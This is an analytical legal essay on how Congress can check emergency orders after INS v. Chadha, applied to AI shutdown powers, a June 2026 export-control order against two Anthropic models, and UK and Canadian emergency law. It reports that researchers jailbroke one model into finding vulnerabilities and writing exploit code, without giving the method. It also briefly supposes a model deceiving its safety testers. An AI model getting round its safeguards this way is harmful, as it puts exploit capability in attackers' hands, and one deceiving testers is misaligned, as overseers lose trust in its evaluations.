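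### An order that lapses unless Congress approves it

*Chadha* is harder to apply to an approval rule. Suppose an emergency order lapses on day 30 unless Congress approves it by joint resolution. Either chamber can end the order by voting against the resolution. In practice that is a one-chamber veto, and the courts have not decided whether it is allowed.

Lawyers have already argued about whether the REINS Act, a bill that has passed the House but never become law, is consistent with *Chadha*. The bill would stop major regulations from taking effect until Congress approved them by joint resolution. Supporters argue that approval goes through both chambers and the President, which is all that *Chadha* requires, and that a chamber does not legislate by declining to pass something. Opponents reply that the bill would let one chamber block a regulation that an agency had lawfully made. The Congressional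 Research Service suggests that the answer may depend on whether Congress is voting on a finished legal rule or only on a proposal.

An emergency order looks worse than a REINS regulation on that test because it is already in force. A better test, though, is to compare what happens when a chamber votes no with what happens when it does nothing. Chadha would have remained in the country if the House had done nothing, so the vote itself changed his rights. Under the approval rule, the order ends on day 30 whether the House votes no or does nothing, because that deadline is set by a statute that both chambers passed and a President signed.

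The majority opinion also gives some support to this reading. It lists time limits on authority among the controls that "lie well within Congress' constitutional power", and it quotes Madison's remark that legislatures could limit the duration of doubtful laws, "to require renewal instead of repeal". White had argued that when neither chamber objected to a suspension, their silence amounted to approval, but the majority refused to accept that Congress could make law by staying silent. An approval rule avoids that problem because nothing is enacted under it when Congress stays silent.

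The drafting still matters, and the safest version gives the executive a power that lasts only 30 days and leaves anything longer to a new law, much as section 122 of the Trade Act does with its 150-day tariffs. Two tempting changes would probably be unconstitutional. If the statute ended the order as soon as one chamber rejected it, a vote on day 6 would cut the order short by 24 days and would be a legislative act under Burger's test. If the statute let the two chambers extend the order by concurrent resolution, Congress would be prolonging a legal restriction without presenting the extension to the President, which *Chadha* requires even when he supports it.

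### What the ruling changed

Joe Biden, then a senator, described the reaction to Chadha in Congress as "near panic". Lawmakers amended some of the affected statutes and left others unchanged. The 1985 change to the National Emergencies Act kept the fast-track procedure for ending an emergency but made the resolution subject to the President's veto.

Votes since then give a rough idea of how much losing the legislative veto has mattered. Both chambers had passed the first border-wall resolution by 14 March 2019, so the emergency would have ended that day under the original Act. The COVID-19 emergency would have ended on 29 March 2023, only 12 days before President Biden signed the resolution. These comparisons assume that members would have voted the same way if their votes had been final. Some of the Republicans who voted to end the wall emergency might not have done so, because dissent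 has less effect when a veto is certain. *Chadha* governs only federal statutes, and states have had to answer the question under their own constitutions, as Pennsylvania did in a dispute over its governor's COVID-19 emergency.

Congress never amended section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution in the same way, so the section still lets it order the withdrawal of forces from hostilities by concurrent resolution. White assumed that the ruling had invalidated the clause. The clause does fit Burger's definition, since a binding order to withdraw changes the duties of the President and the armed forces. The argument for the clause is that *Chadha* concerned power that Congress had delegated, and a President who fights without authorisation is not using delegated power. On this view, a resolution against him only records that Congress has not agreed to a war, a decision the Constitution gives to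 Congress, and does not take back any power granted by statute. No court has settled the point, and a President who considers section 5(c) void can ignore a resolution passed under it.

That argument could not apply to an AI shutdown ordered under a statute, because the power would come from Congress. It could apply only if a President claimed constitutional power to act against an AI system without a statute.

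Committee vetoes remained common after *Chadha*. By Fisher's count, Congress enacted nearly 1,000 new legislative vetoes between the ruling and the end of 2013, although that figure appears to include budget provisions that Congress repeats every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) reports that one-chamber and two-chamber vetoes largely disappeared from new laws, while committees and subcommittees kept approving and blocking agency decisions. They usually do so when an agency wants to reprogram money, which means moving it between purposes within the same account. *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005), also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that agencies routinely ask the relevant committee first. A spending law for 2026 still requires both Appropriations Committees to give approval before one agency fund can levy certain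 charges.

No court would enforce these clauses. Agencies comply because the same committees write their budgets, and an agency that ignored a clause could lose all its flexibility to move money the next year. This works for small decisions that come up every year between the same people. A shutdown order in an AI emergency would be a large and perhaps unique decision, probably with the President's personal backing, and an official would have much less reason to yield to a committee to protect next year's budget.

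### What Congress may still use

Every lawful substitute for the legislative veto either goes through both chambers and the President or depends on a date fixed in advance for its legal effect. The table compares how these substitutes would work against an AI shutdown order.

| Tool | If Congress does nothing | Main difficulty in an AI emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period before an action takes effect | The action goes ahead | It delays an order meant to work within hours |
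| Joint resolution of disapproval | The order continues | The President can veto it |
| Joint resolution of approval | The order lapses | A necessary order can lapse too |
| Expiry date on the underlying power | The power ends | The date may be years away |
| Spending limit | The order continues | Enforcing a shutdown may cost very little |

The majority in *Chadha* approved of waiting periods, in which an agency reports its plan and then waits, often for 30 or 45 days, so that Congress has time to pass a law against it. White thought this a poor replacement for the veto because Congress still needs a new law to stop anything. Waiting periods suit emergencies especially badly, but a statute can allow temporary action during the wait. For example, when a President asks Congress to cancel spending it has approved, he can in some circumstances withhold the money while Congress considers the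 request. A similar AI law might let officials disconnect a model at once but make them wait before ordering anything irreversible, such as the deletion of its weights (the numerical values it learns in training).

Congress has also tried extending the waiting period. Under a 2017 law on Russia sanctions, certain actions must wait 30 days. If Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval in that time, the wait continues while the President decides whether to sign it and, after a veto, while Congress attempts an override. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such extensions. They let Congress prolong a delay without the President's consent, but only long enough to finish the process that *Chadha* requires.

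Disapproval resolutions work best when the President does not want to defend the action. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress has used them to overturn a previous administration's regulations. They will rarely help in an AI emergency, because the President who issued the order will normally still be in office.

A spending limit forbids an agency to use public money for a stated purpose. It must be enacted like any other law, but Congress can put it in a budget bill that the President can't veto without also rejecting funding he wants. It may have little effect on an order to shut down an AI model, because once a company has switched the model off, the government may have to spend almost nothing to keep it off.

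In 1984, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a lawful way for Congress to recreate the one-chamber veto. Selected executive decisions would take effect only if Congress passed a law confirming them, and fast-track rules would guarantee a prompt vote. A majority in either chamber could then block a decision, as it could before Chadha. Without the guaranteed vote, a committee chair could kill a decision that most members supported. The guarantee depends on each chamber's willingness to follow its own rules, which the House abandoned in the tariff dispute.

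### A committee veto over an AI shutdown

Suppose Congress wants something faster than any of these. Congress passes and the President signs a law that lets the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend an AI model for 30 days at a time. Any order ends immediately if a joint committee of ten senators and ten representatives votes to cancel it. The members have security clearances and technical staff, and can meet overnight. On the third day of a suspension, they vote 12 to 8 to cancel the order.

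This arrangement has many advantages in an emergency, since twelve informed people have done in three days what Congress has never done in fewer than 17, but it is clearly invalid under *Chadha*. The vote would end the company's duty to keep the model offline and the Secretary's power to require it, so it would alter the rights and duties of people outside Congress. That would make it a legislative act, which needs a majority of both chambers, and twelve members fall even further short of that than the House did in 1975. The President's signature on the original law would not help, because the Court held that a President's agreement cannot cure a constitutional defect. Even White, who would have upheld the other vetoes, set committee vetoes aside as a separate question.

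Congress has tried to get around the problem by changing who votes. In 1986 it created a board of nine members of Congress with a veto over the authority that ran Washington's two main airports, and declared that they served "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users. The Supreme Court struck the board down in 1991. Congress then replaced the veto with a power to make recommendations and delay the authority's decisions for up to 60 days while Congress considered them. A federal appeals court rejected that too in 1994, and Congress abolished the board in 1996.

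Even a committee power to pause a shutdown for a week would face the same objection. Courts have accepted one kind of pause in government contract disputes. When a losing bidder files a protest, the award generally stops while the Comptroller General, an official who answers to Congress, reviews the protest. Two appeals courts upheld this pause, partly because it was short and the agency could override it for urgent reasons. The court in the airport case added that the bidder, an outside party, triggered the pause, while the airport board could impose a delay at its own discretion. An AI law could copy the contract model by pausing a shutdown whenever the company protested, but it would need an override for urgent cases, which the Secretary would invoke in every AI emergency.

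The invalid veto might still work for a while, but only against orders that the Secretary was willing to give up. If the Secretary obeyed the committee, as the INS obeyed the House, the company would have its model back and no reason to sue. Anyone else who sued would have to show that lifting the order had injured them. If the Secretary refused, the company would have to ask a court to enforce the committee's vote, and under *Chadha* it would lose.

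The larger danger is that a court could sever the veto, as courts usually do, and leave the rest of the law in force. The Secretary could then still shut down models, and the committee could not stop him. Members who had voted for the law only because it included a check would have created an unchecked power by mistake. Congress could prevent this with a clause that ends the shutdown power if a court strikes down the veto. The clause would protect the bargain, but it would also give any company under an order a strong argument for voiding the entire power, possibly during a real emergency.

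A lawful version would keep the committee but remove its power to decide. The Secretary's orders could last seven days unless Congress approved a longer period, and the committee could receive the evidence on the first day, question officials and publish a recommendation by the third. Its report could trigger an immediate floor vote in both chambers, since each chamber may arrange its own business. If the committee recommended ending the order and most of Congress agreed, the order would end on day 7 without a vote or a signature. The company would wait four days longer than under the imagined veto, and the government would have a week to persuade both chambers to extend the order.

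## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and which US tools could reach it

The Secretary's order in that example has a real precedent, though the committee is imaginary. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days, and Lutnick ended it himself after negotiating with the company. Two weeks later, members of Congress were still questioning officials about how he had made the decision.

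### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

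Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the finding with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily, and that he refused. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

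Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs an export licence for a stated activity. The Commerce Department sends these letters privately, and they take effect at once. This one covered exports of the two models to any country and access by any "foreign person", including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

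The restriction did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone within hours.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. He said the government used export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

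In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

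Anthropic later reported that all eight of the other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the case for singling out Fable 5 was poor. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Outside the company, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

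A legislator judging the order in its first week would have had Anthropic's detailed defence of its own product and very little from the government to compare it with. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

### What Congress knew by day six

Members of Congress first learned about the order mainly from the company it targeted. Reporters saw a copy of the letter on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day.

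That Tuesday, several members told CyberScoop that they did not know enough to judge the order (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, was withholding judgment because he had not been able to get a briefing on the reasoning. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, had not seen a full justification and was sceptical because the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the government was right to treat AI hacking as a security issue, but worried about cutting off the people who defend American networks.

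On 18 June four House members wrote to Lutnick: California Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Florida Republican Scott Franklin. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions. They asked which statutes Lutnick had relied on, whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume and on what criteria. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

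A legislator would need to answer these questions before voting to reverse an order. Eight days was a tight deadline for a government department, but even an on-time reply would have arrived two weeks after the shutdown. A law requiring the Secretary to send Congress the same information with the order would have saved most of that time.

### How the order ended

Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on 26 June, the House members' deadline for answers. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list covered roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, according to Lau and colleagues. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

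The matching dates are weak evidence that the House letter influenced Lutnick. Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials almost every day since 12 June, and he credited the company's engagement with the government for the progress. He was also under pressure from security experts and a lawsuit.

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. White House officials had first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's most advanced models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and the officials settled for less. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

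Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Lutnick warned that he could reconsider if the company did not keep its commitments. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

A vote in Congress to end the order would have restored the models without these commitments, and the government would have lost its leverage to get the filter. Members who thought Lutnick had overreacted might still have preferred the negotiated result. But Congress had no say in what he could demand in exchange for lifting the order, and his warning meant that Anthropic still faced the threat of another order after the first had ended.

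### Letters, a hearing and more letters

No resolution or bill to reverse the order appears in the accounts of the episode by Lau and colleagues, the law firm Mayer Brown or the senators who wrote to the administration in August. A member of Congress could have introduced one without attracting notice, but none seems to have affected the outcome. On 25 June, while the order was still in force, the House science committee did advance ten AI-related bills, including one to create a voluntary system for reporting flaws in AI models.

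Some members of Congress responded to the order by calling for a permanent AI law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". She and Obernolte had already published a 269-page draft that would make the largest developers undergo independent audits. A permanent law is a sensible response if the main problem is the lack of general standards, but a bill of that length could not have passed in time to help anyone who needed Fable 5 in June.

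On 14 July, two weeks after the order ended, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls. The hearing was about his agency's budget, as was his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). He told members that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not need their formal approval.

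Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked whether a call from Jassy had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such assessments. Kessler also said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's process for reviewing new models, which is officially voluntary.

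The committee did have some leverage, because Kessler's agency wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Refusing the increase might make officials more careful in future, but it could not have brought a model back in June.

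On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials. They argued that officials who use powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They made nine requests, with answers due within 30 days. In one, they asked what law had allowed officials to use the threat of export controls to persuade companies to change their models, and how officials had recorded what was agreed.

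It is unclear whether Lutnick answered either letter. Kessler's testimony partly answered the House members' question about interagency review, but the senators still asked which authorities the government meant to use and how it would decide to lift a restriction, much as the House members had in June. In mid-September Obernolte, Lieu and Franklin joined seven colleagues in urging House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House was about to leave for a recess that would run through the midterm elections.

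### The Export Control Reform Act

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

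The department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often come before a published restriction on the same trade. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was new, as was treating the use of an AI model over the internet as an export.

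The second step is legally doubtful. A Fable 5 user sends prompts to Anthropic's computers and receives answers, but never the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. For example, they let companies give foreigners in the United States a finished program even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

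Rozenshtein takes the government's position more seriously. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers.

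Congress had been considering bills that would settle the question in the department's favour. A bipartisan 2024 bill would have given the department express authority over AI systems, according to Reuters' *US Lawmakers Unveil Bill to Make It Easier to Restrict Exports* (2024). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Senate passage in June would have strengthened Lutnick's legal position.

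The 2018 Act gives Congress no special way to cancel a licence requirement, so Congress would have needed to pass an ordinary bill. The Act sets no deadline for approving a requirement, guarantees no vote on ending one, and has no expiry date. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the law also lets the department allow or block chip exports without congressional input. Under a pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would have more say when the department changes those rules, but the bill's supporters mainly want to stop administrations from loosening limits on sales to China, which is the opposite of the worry the Anthropic order raised.

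### No emergency to terminate

Congress could not have used the National Emergencies Act to end Lutnick's order, because neither of the provisions he cited requires a declared emergency. Even if Congress had ended every national emergency then in effect, Anthropic would still have needed a licence.

After the previous export statute lapsed in 2001, Presidents kept export controls in force by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress could then have challenged the legal basis of a letter like Lutnick's by voting to end that emergency. This changed in 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act gave the controls permanent authority. Congress had good reason to stop relying on emergency powers for routine licensing, but it lost its only guaranteed route to a vote.

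Even that route would probably have been too slow. If a member had introduced a termination resolution on the evening of 12 June and Congress had matched the 17-day record, both chambers would have passed it by 29 June. Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, when the President would still have had more than a week to decide whether to veto the resolution.

### The Congressional Review Act and orders to one company

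The Congressional Review Act looks more promising because it covers agency rules whether or not there is an emergency. Agencies must report new rules to Congress, and once a disapproval resolution cancels a rule, the agency cannot issue another in substantially the same form without new authority from Congress. That restriction would have been useful here because Lutnick had reserved the right to act again.

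The Congressional Review Act almost certainly does not cover an is-informed letter to Anthropic about two of its products, because it excludes "any rule of particular applicability". The Act otherwise borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. That definition is broad enough to include some statements that apply to a single company.

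Whether a rule is general seems to depend on whom the agency is regulating, not on how many other people feel the effects. The statute's examples of excluded rules include those that set future rates or prices, and an order fixing one electricity company's rates affects every household it supplies. This is a good answer to any supporter of disapproval who argues that the order was general in practice because it removed a product from a vast number of users around the world.

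Congress has sometimes ignored the limits of the Act. In 2025 it used disapproval resolutions to cancel waivers that let California set its own vehicle emissions standards, even though the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, had said the waivers were not rules. The administration wanted the waivers gone, so it sent them to Congress as rules and supported the resolutions. An administration defending its own AI order would not submit the order as a rule and would oppose a resolution against it.

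The timetable would also have been an obstacle. Thirty senators can force a disapproval resolution out of committee, but only 20 calendar days after Congress receives the rule or the rule is published, whichever is later. Lutnick's order lasted only 18 days. The House has no comparable procedure, so its leaders could have refused to hold a vote.

### Other powers the government could have used

If the administration had relied on IEEPA instead, it might have based the order on the existing emergency declared in Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. Members of Congress could then have sought a vote under the National Emergencies Act. But, as with the tariffs on Canada, they could have voted only on ending the entire emergency, including the basis for any unrelated measures against foreign technology.

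The government had good reasons to avoid IEEPA. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that officials designed the existing emergency order for imports and that it requires them to identify particular foreign adversaries. IEEPA also bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. And the Treasury office that runs sanctions under IEEPA has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. So IEEPA, which would have given members of Congress a way to seek a vote, was also harder to use against Anthropic. An administration would probably have preferred export controls even if it had never thought about Congress.

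The Defense Production Act raises a different problem, because the government could use it to force a company to supply or change a model. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its limits on military use. Common Cause (2026) reported that if Anthropic did not comply, the government might use the Act to make it tailor its model. The Act lets the President require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and he does not have to declare a national emergency first. Whether it could also force a developer to remove a model's safeguards is a harder legal question.

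Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress would normally have to wait years for the chance to refuse, and letting the power lapse would affect every industry that depends on the Act. Expiry also may not stop measures already under way. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorises surveillance of foreigners' communications, lapsed on 12 June, the day of the Anthropic order, because Congress could not agree on an extension. Intelligence agencies were still expected to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under existing certifications, according to Lau and colleagues. If Congress wants an order to stop when the power behind it expires, it needs to write that into the statute.

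| Statute | Possible use in an AI emergency | Reversal route | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence for foreign access to a named model, as in June 2026 | Ordinary bill | No guaranteed vote and no end date |
| IEEPA | Ban dealings between an AI company and foreign users | Joint resolution ending the declared emergency | The President can veto it, and it ends the whole emergency |
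| Defense Production Act | Make a developer supply or change a model | Ordinary bill, or refusal to renew the Act | Renewal dates are usually years apart |
| Congressional Review Act (grants no emergency power) | None of its own, but it can cancel a published rule covering many AI models | Joint resolution of disapproval | It excludes orders to one company, and the President can veto the resolution |

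### What the courts could offer

Anthropic's customers had one way to challenge the order without Congress, which was to sue. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. The company argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the statute. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel.

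The case would not have been easy, because Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the provisions that people normally use to challenge agency decisions in court, which left Legion fewer grounds on which to sue. A lawsuit can still stop an order faster than a bill can, since one judge can block it temporarily without waiting for a committee, a second chamber or the President. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government from labelling the company a supply chain risk, and in August she ruled against the Pentagon's measures, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But a judge decides whether an order is lawful, so if Lutnick's order was lawful but unwise, only the executive or Congress could correct it.

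### Letters and published rules

The department could have acted in a way that Congress could overturn more easily. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could publish a control on every model with the technical features that worry them. Such a control would apply to many companies, so it would probably count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The House members had asked in June whether Lutnick intended to do this. When members pressed Kessler at the July hearing about making rules in advance, he said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

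The letter is more convenient for an official than a rule because it takes effect within hours, leaves the terms of release open to negotiation, and is not covered by the Congressional Review Act. Congress therefore has more power over a rule for the whole industry than over an order against one company, although the single company is more exposed to a personal or political grudge.

Congress could close part of this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that an is-informed letter about an AI model expires unless the department replaces it with a published rule within a set time. A 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, because the order ended on day 18. A 14-day limit would have lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 26 June, four days earlier, if the law also stopped Lutnick from reissuing the letter.

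## Approval deadlines in the United Kingdom and Canada

British law already sets a shorter limit than those 14 days. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, but the regulations lapse a week after they reach Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Canada's Emergencies Act also requires the government to ask both Houses to confirm an emergency. No one in either country has to sign the resolution or can veto it, so neither system has the problem for which the American legislative veto was struck down in *Chadha*.

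### Seven days, then thirty

In the United Kingdom, the monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging this would cause serious delay. They can do so only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need is urgent. Ministers can use Part 2 even where an ordinary law covers the same situation, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough.

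Whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement that specifies the nature of the emergency and declares that the conditions are met, that the measures are appropriate and proportionate, and that they respect human rights law. The test is only whether the minister "is satisfied" on these points, so a minister could fill most of the statement with standard wording. Even so, Anthropic and Congress would have learned more about the reasons for the June 2026 order from such a statement than they did from Lutnick's letter.

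The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do. They can ban an activity, confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation, and let an official give orders by word of mouth. These powers are easily enough to close a data centre or seize its servers. The regulations cannot conscript anyone, ban a strike, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2. The longest prison sentence they can create is three months, which might not deter the executives of a large AI company, but deterrence matters less when a minister can seize the hardware.

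A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament "as soon as is reasonably practicable". From that day, both Houses have seven days to approve them. If either House rejects them or doesn't vote, the regulations lapse. If both approve, the regulations still end 30 days after the minister made them. Ministers can then make new regulations, and the seven days start again.

The seven days run from when the regulations are laid before Parliament, and the Act sets no fixed number of days for laying them. A recall rule partly makes up for this. If either House is due to be away for more than five days after the regulations are made, its Speaker must arrange for it to meet within those five days. If a minister makes regulations on the first day of the August recess, and Parliament returns and receives them on day 5, the time for approval runs out at the end of day 11. The recall rule covers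 recesses and the gap between sessions, but not a general election campaign, when there is no Parliament to recall. Regulations made then would presumably run to the 30-day limit without a vote.

Parliament can also step in after it has approved the regulations. If both Houses resolve to end them, the regulations end the next day unless the resolutions set another time. The two Houses can instead amend the regulations, which Parliament can't normally do. Opponents of the Canada tariffs in the US House had no such option. In an AI emergency, Parliament could keep most of the regulations and remove only the ban on one model.

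Parliament can stop the regulations most easily in the first week, when either House can do so by withholding approval. After that, both Houses must agree to stop them. Governments usually control the House of Commons but usually lack a majority in the unelected House of Lords. The Lords is therefore less dependent on the government, but it can stop the regulations alone only in the first week, and by convention it rarely rejects regulations.

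The Act puts no limit on how many times ministers can remake the regulations. In February 2004, MPs in committee considered an amendment to the bill that would have ended any series of regulations after 90 days and barred new ones for the same emergency (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 25*, 2004). Patrick Mercer, a Conservative MP, proposed that a joint committee of privy counsellors, senior politicians who can receive confidential briefings, should check regulations before the two Houses did (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). The Act includes neither proposal. Mercer's committee would have suited an AI emergency, because the case for a shutdown may rest on classified tests that ordinary members cannot see.

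### Would an AI incident count?

The 2004 Act defines an emergency mainly by its consequences. It covers an "event or situation" that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The Emergency Powers Act 1920, which it replaced, originally applied when "any persons or body of persons" had taken or threatened some action, according to Statewatch's *Emergency Powers Acts 1920 and 1964 and Civil Protection in Peacetime Act* (2012). An AI system acting on its own would have fitted that wording badly.

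Damage to human welfare covers only death, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. An AI-run attack that stopped bank payments or cut off electricity would clearly qualify. The event can also happen abroad, so a model running in an American data centre could cause a British emergency, although British regulations would give little control over the data centre.

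The conditions would be much harder to meet in a case like Fable 5. Nobody had reported any damage when Lutnick sent his letter, so a British minister would have had to declare that an emergency was "about to occur" because someone might use a jailbreak to attack something on the list. Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities would also have counted against the order, since it is hard to call a ban on one model necessary if attackers can switch to another. The conditions would probably not have been met on those facts, though a court might hesitate to overrule a minister who had seen secret evidence of a planned attack.

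Other AI emergencies could fall outside the Act. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, or a developer found that its model had been deceiving safety testers, the situation might be serious but not yet threaten any harm on the Act's list. Ministers can add the disruption of another "supply, system, facility or service" to the list, but both Houses must approve a draft first, and neither example is really a disruption.

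Official guidance is narrower than the statute. According to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, the Act is meant for a "catastrophic emergency", and the guidance allows its use only as a last resort. The examples are major natural disasters and an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Most AI incidents that would alarm a government would fall well short of that. This would matter less if Parliament created a dedicated power to shut down AI systems, as some in the UK have proposed.

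### Why ministers have never used it

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirmed that no government had used the Part 2 powers. According to the review, ministers normally rely on laws written for specific kinds of emergency, such as a loss of energy or water supply. Parliament has already examined those laws, and the people who have to apply or obey them know what they contain.

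COVID-19 was the obvious occasion to use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the government used other laws, mainly the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and the new Coronavirus Act 2020. One objection to Part 2 was its short deadlines. Professor King told a UK parliamentary committee that monthly renewal of the powers Scotland and Northern Ireland needed would have been "untenable". A commission on public health emergency powers, whose report appears on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's website (2025), also rejected the 2004 Act as a general tool for such emergencies and preferred the 1984 Act.

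The complaint about monthly votes is reasonable for a pandemic, which lasts for years, but would be less so for an AI emergency that lasted two or three weeks. Ministers who can choose between two powers also have a reason to choose the one that requires fewer votes, and Lutnick's export controls required none. A strict approval deadline can therefore lose its effect if a looser law covers the same emergency.

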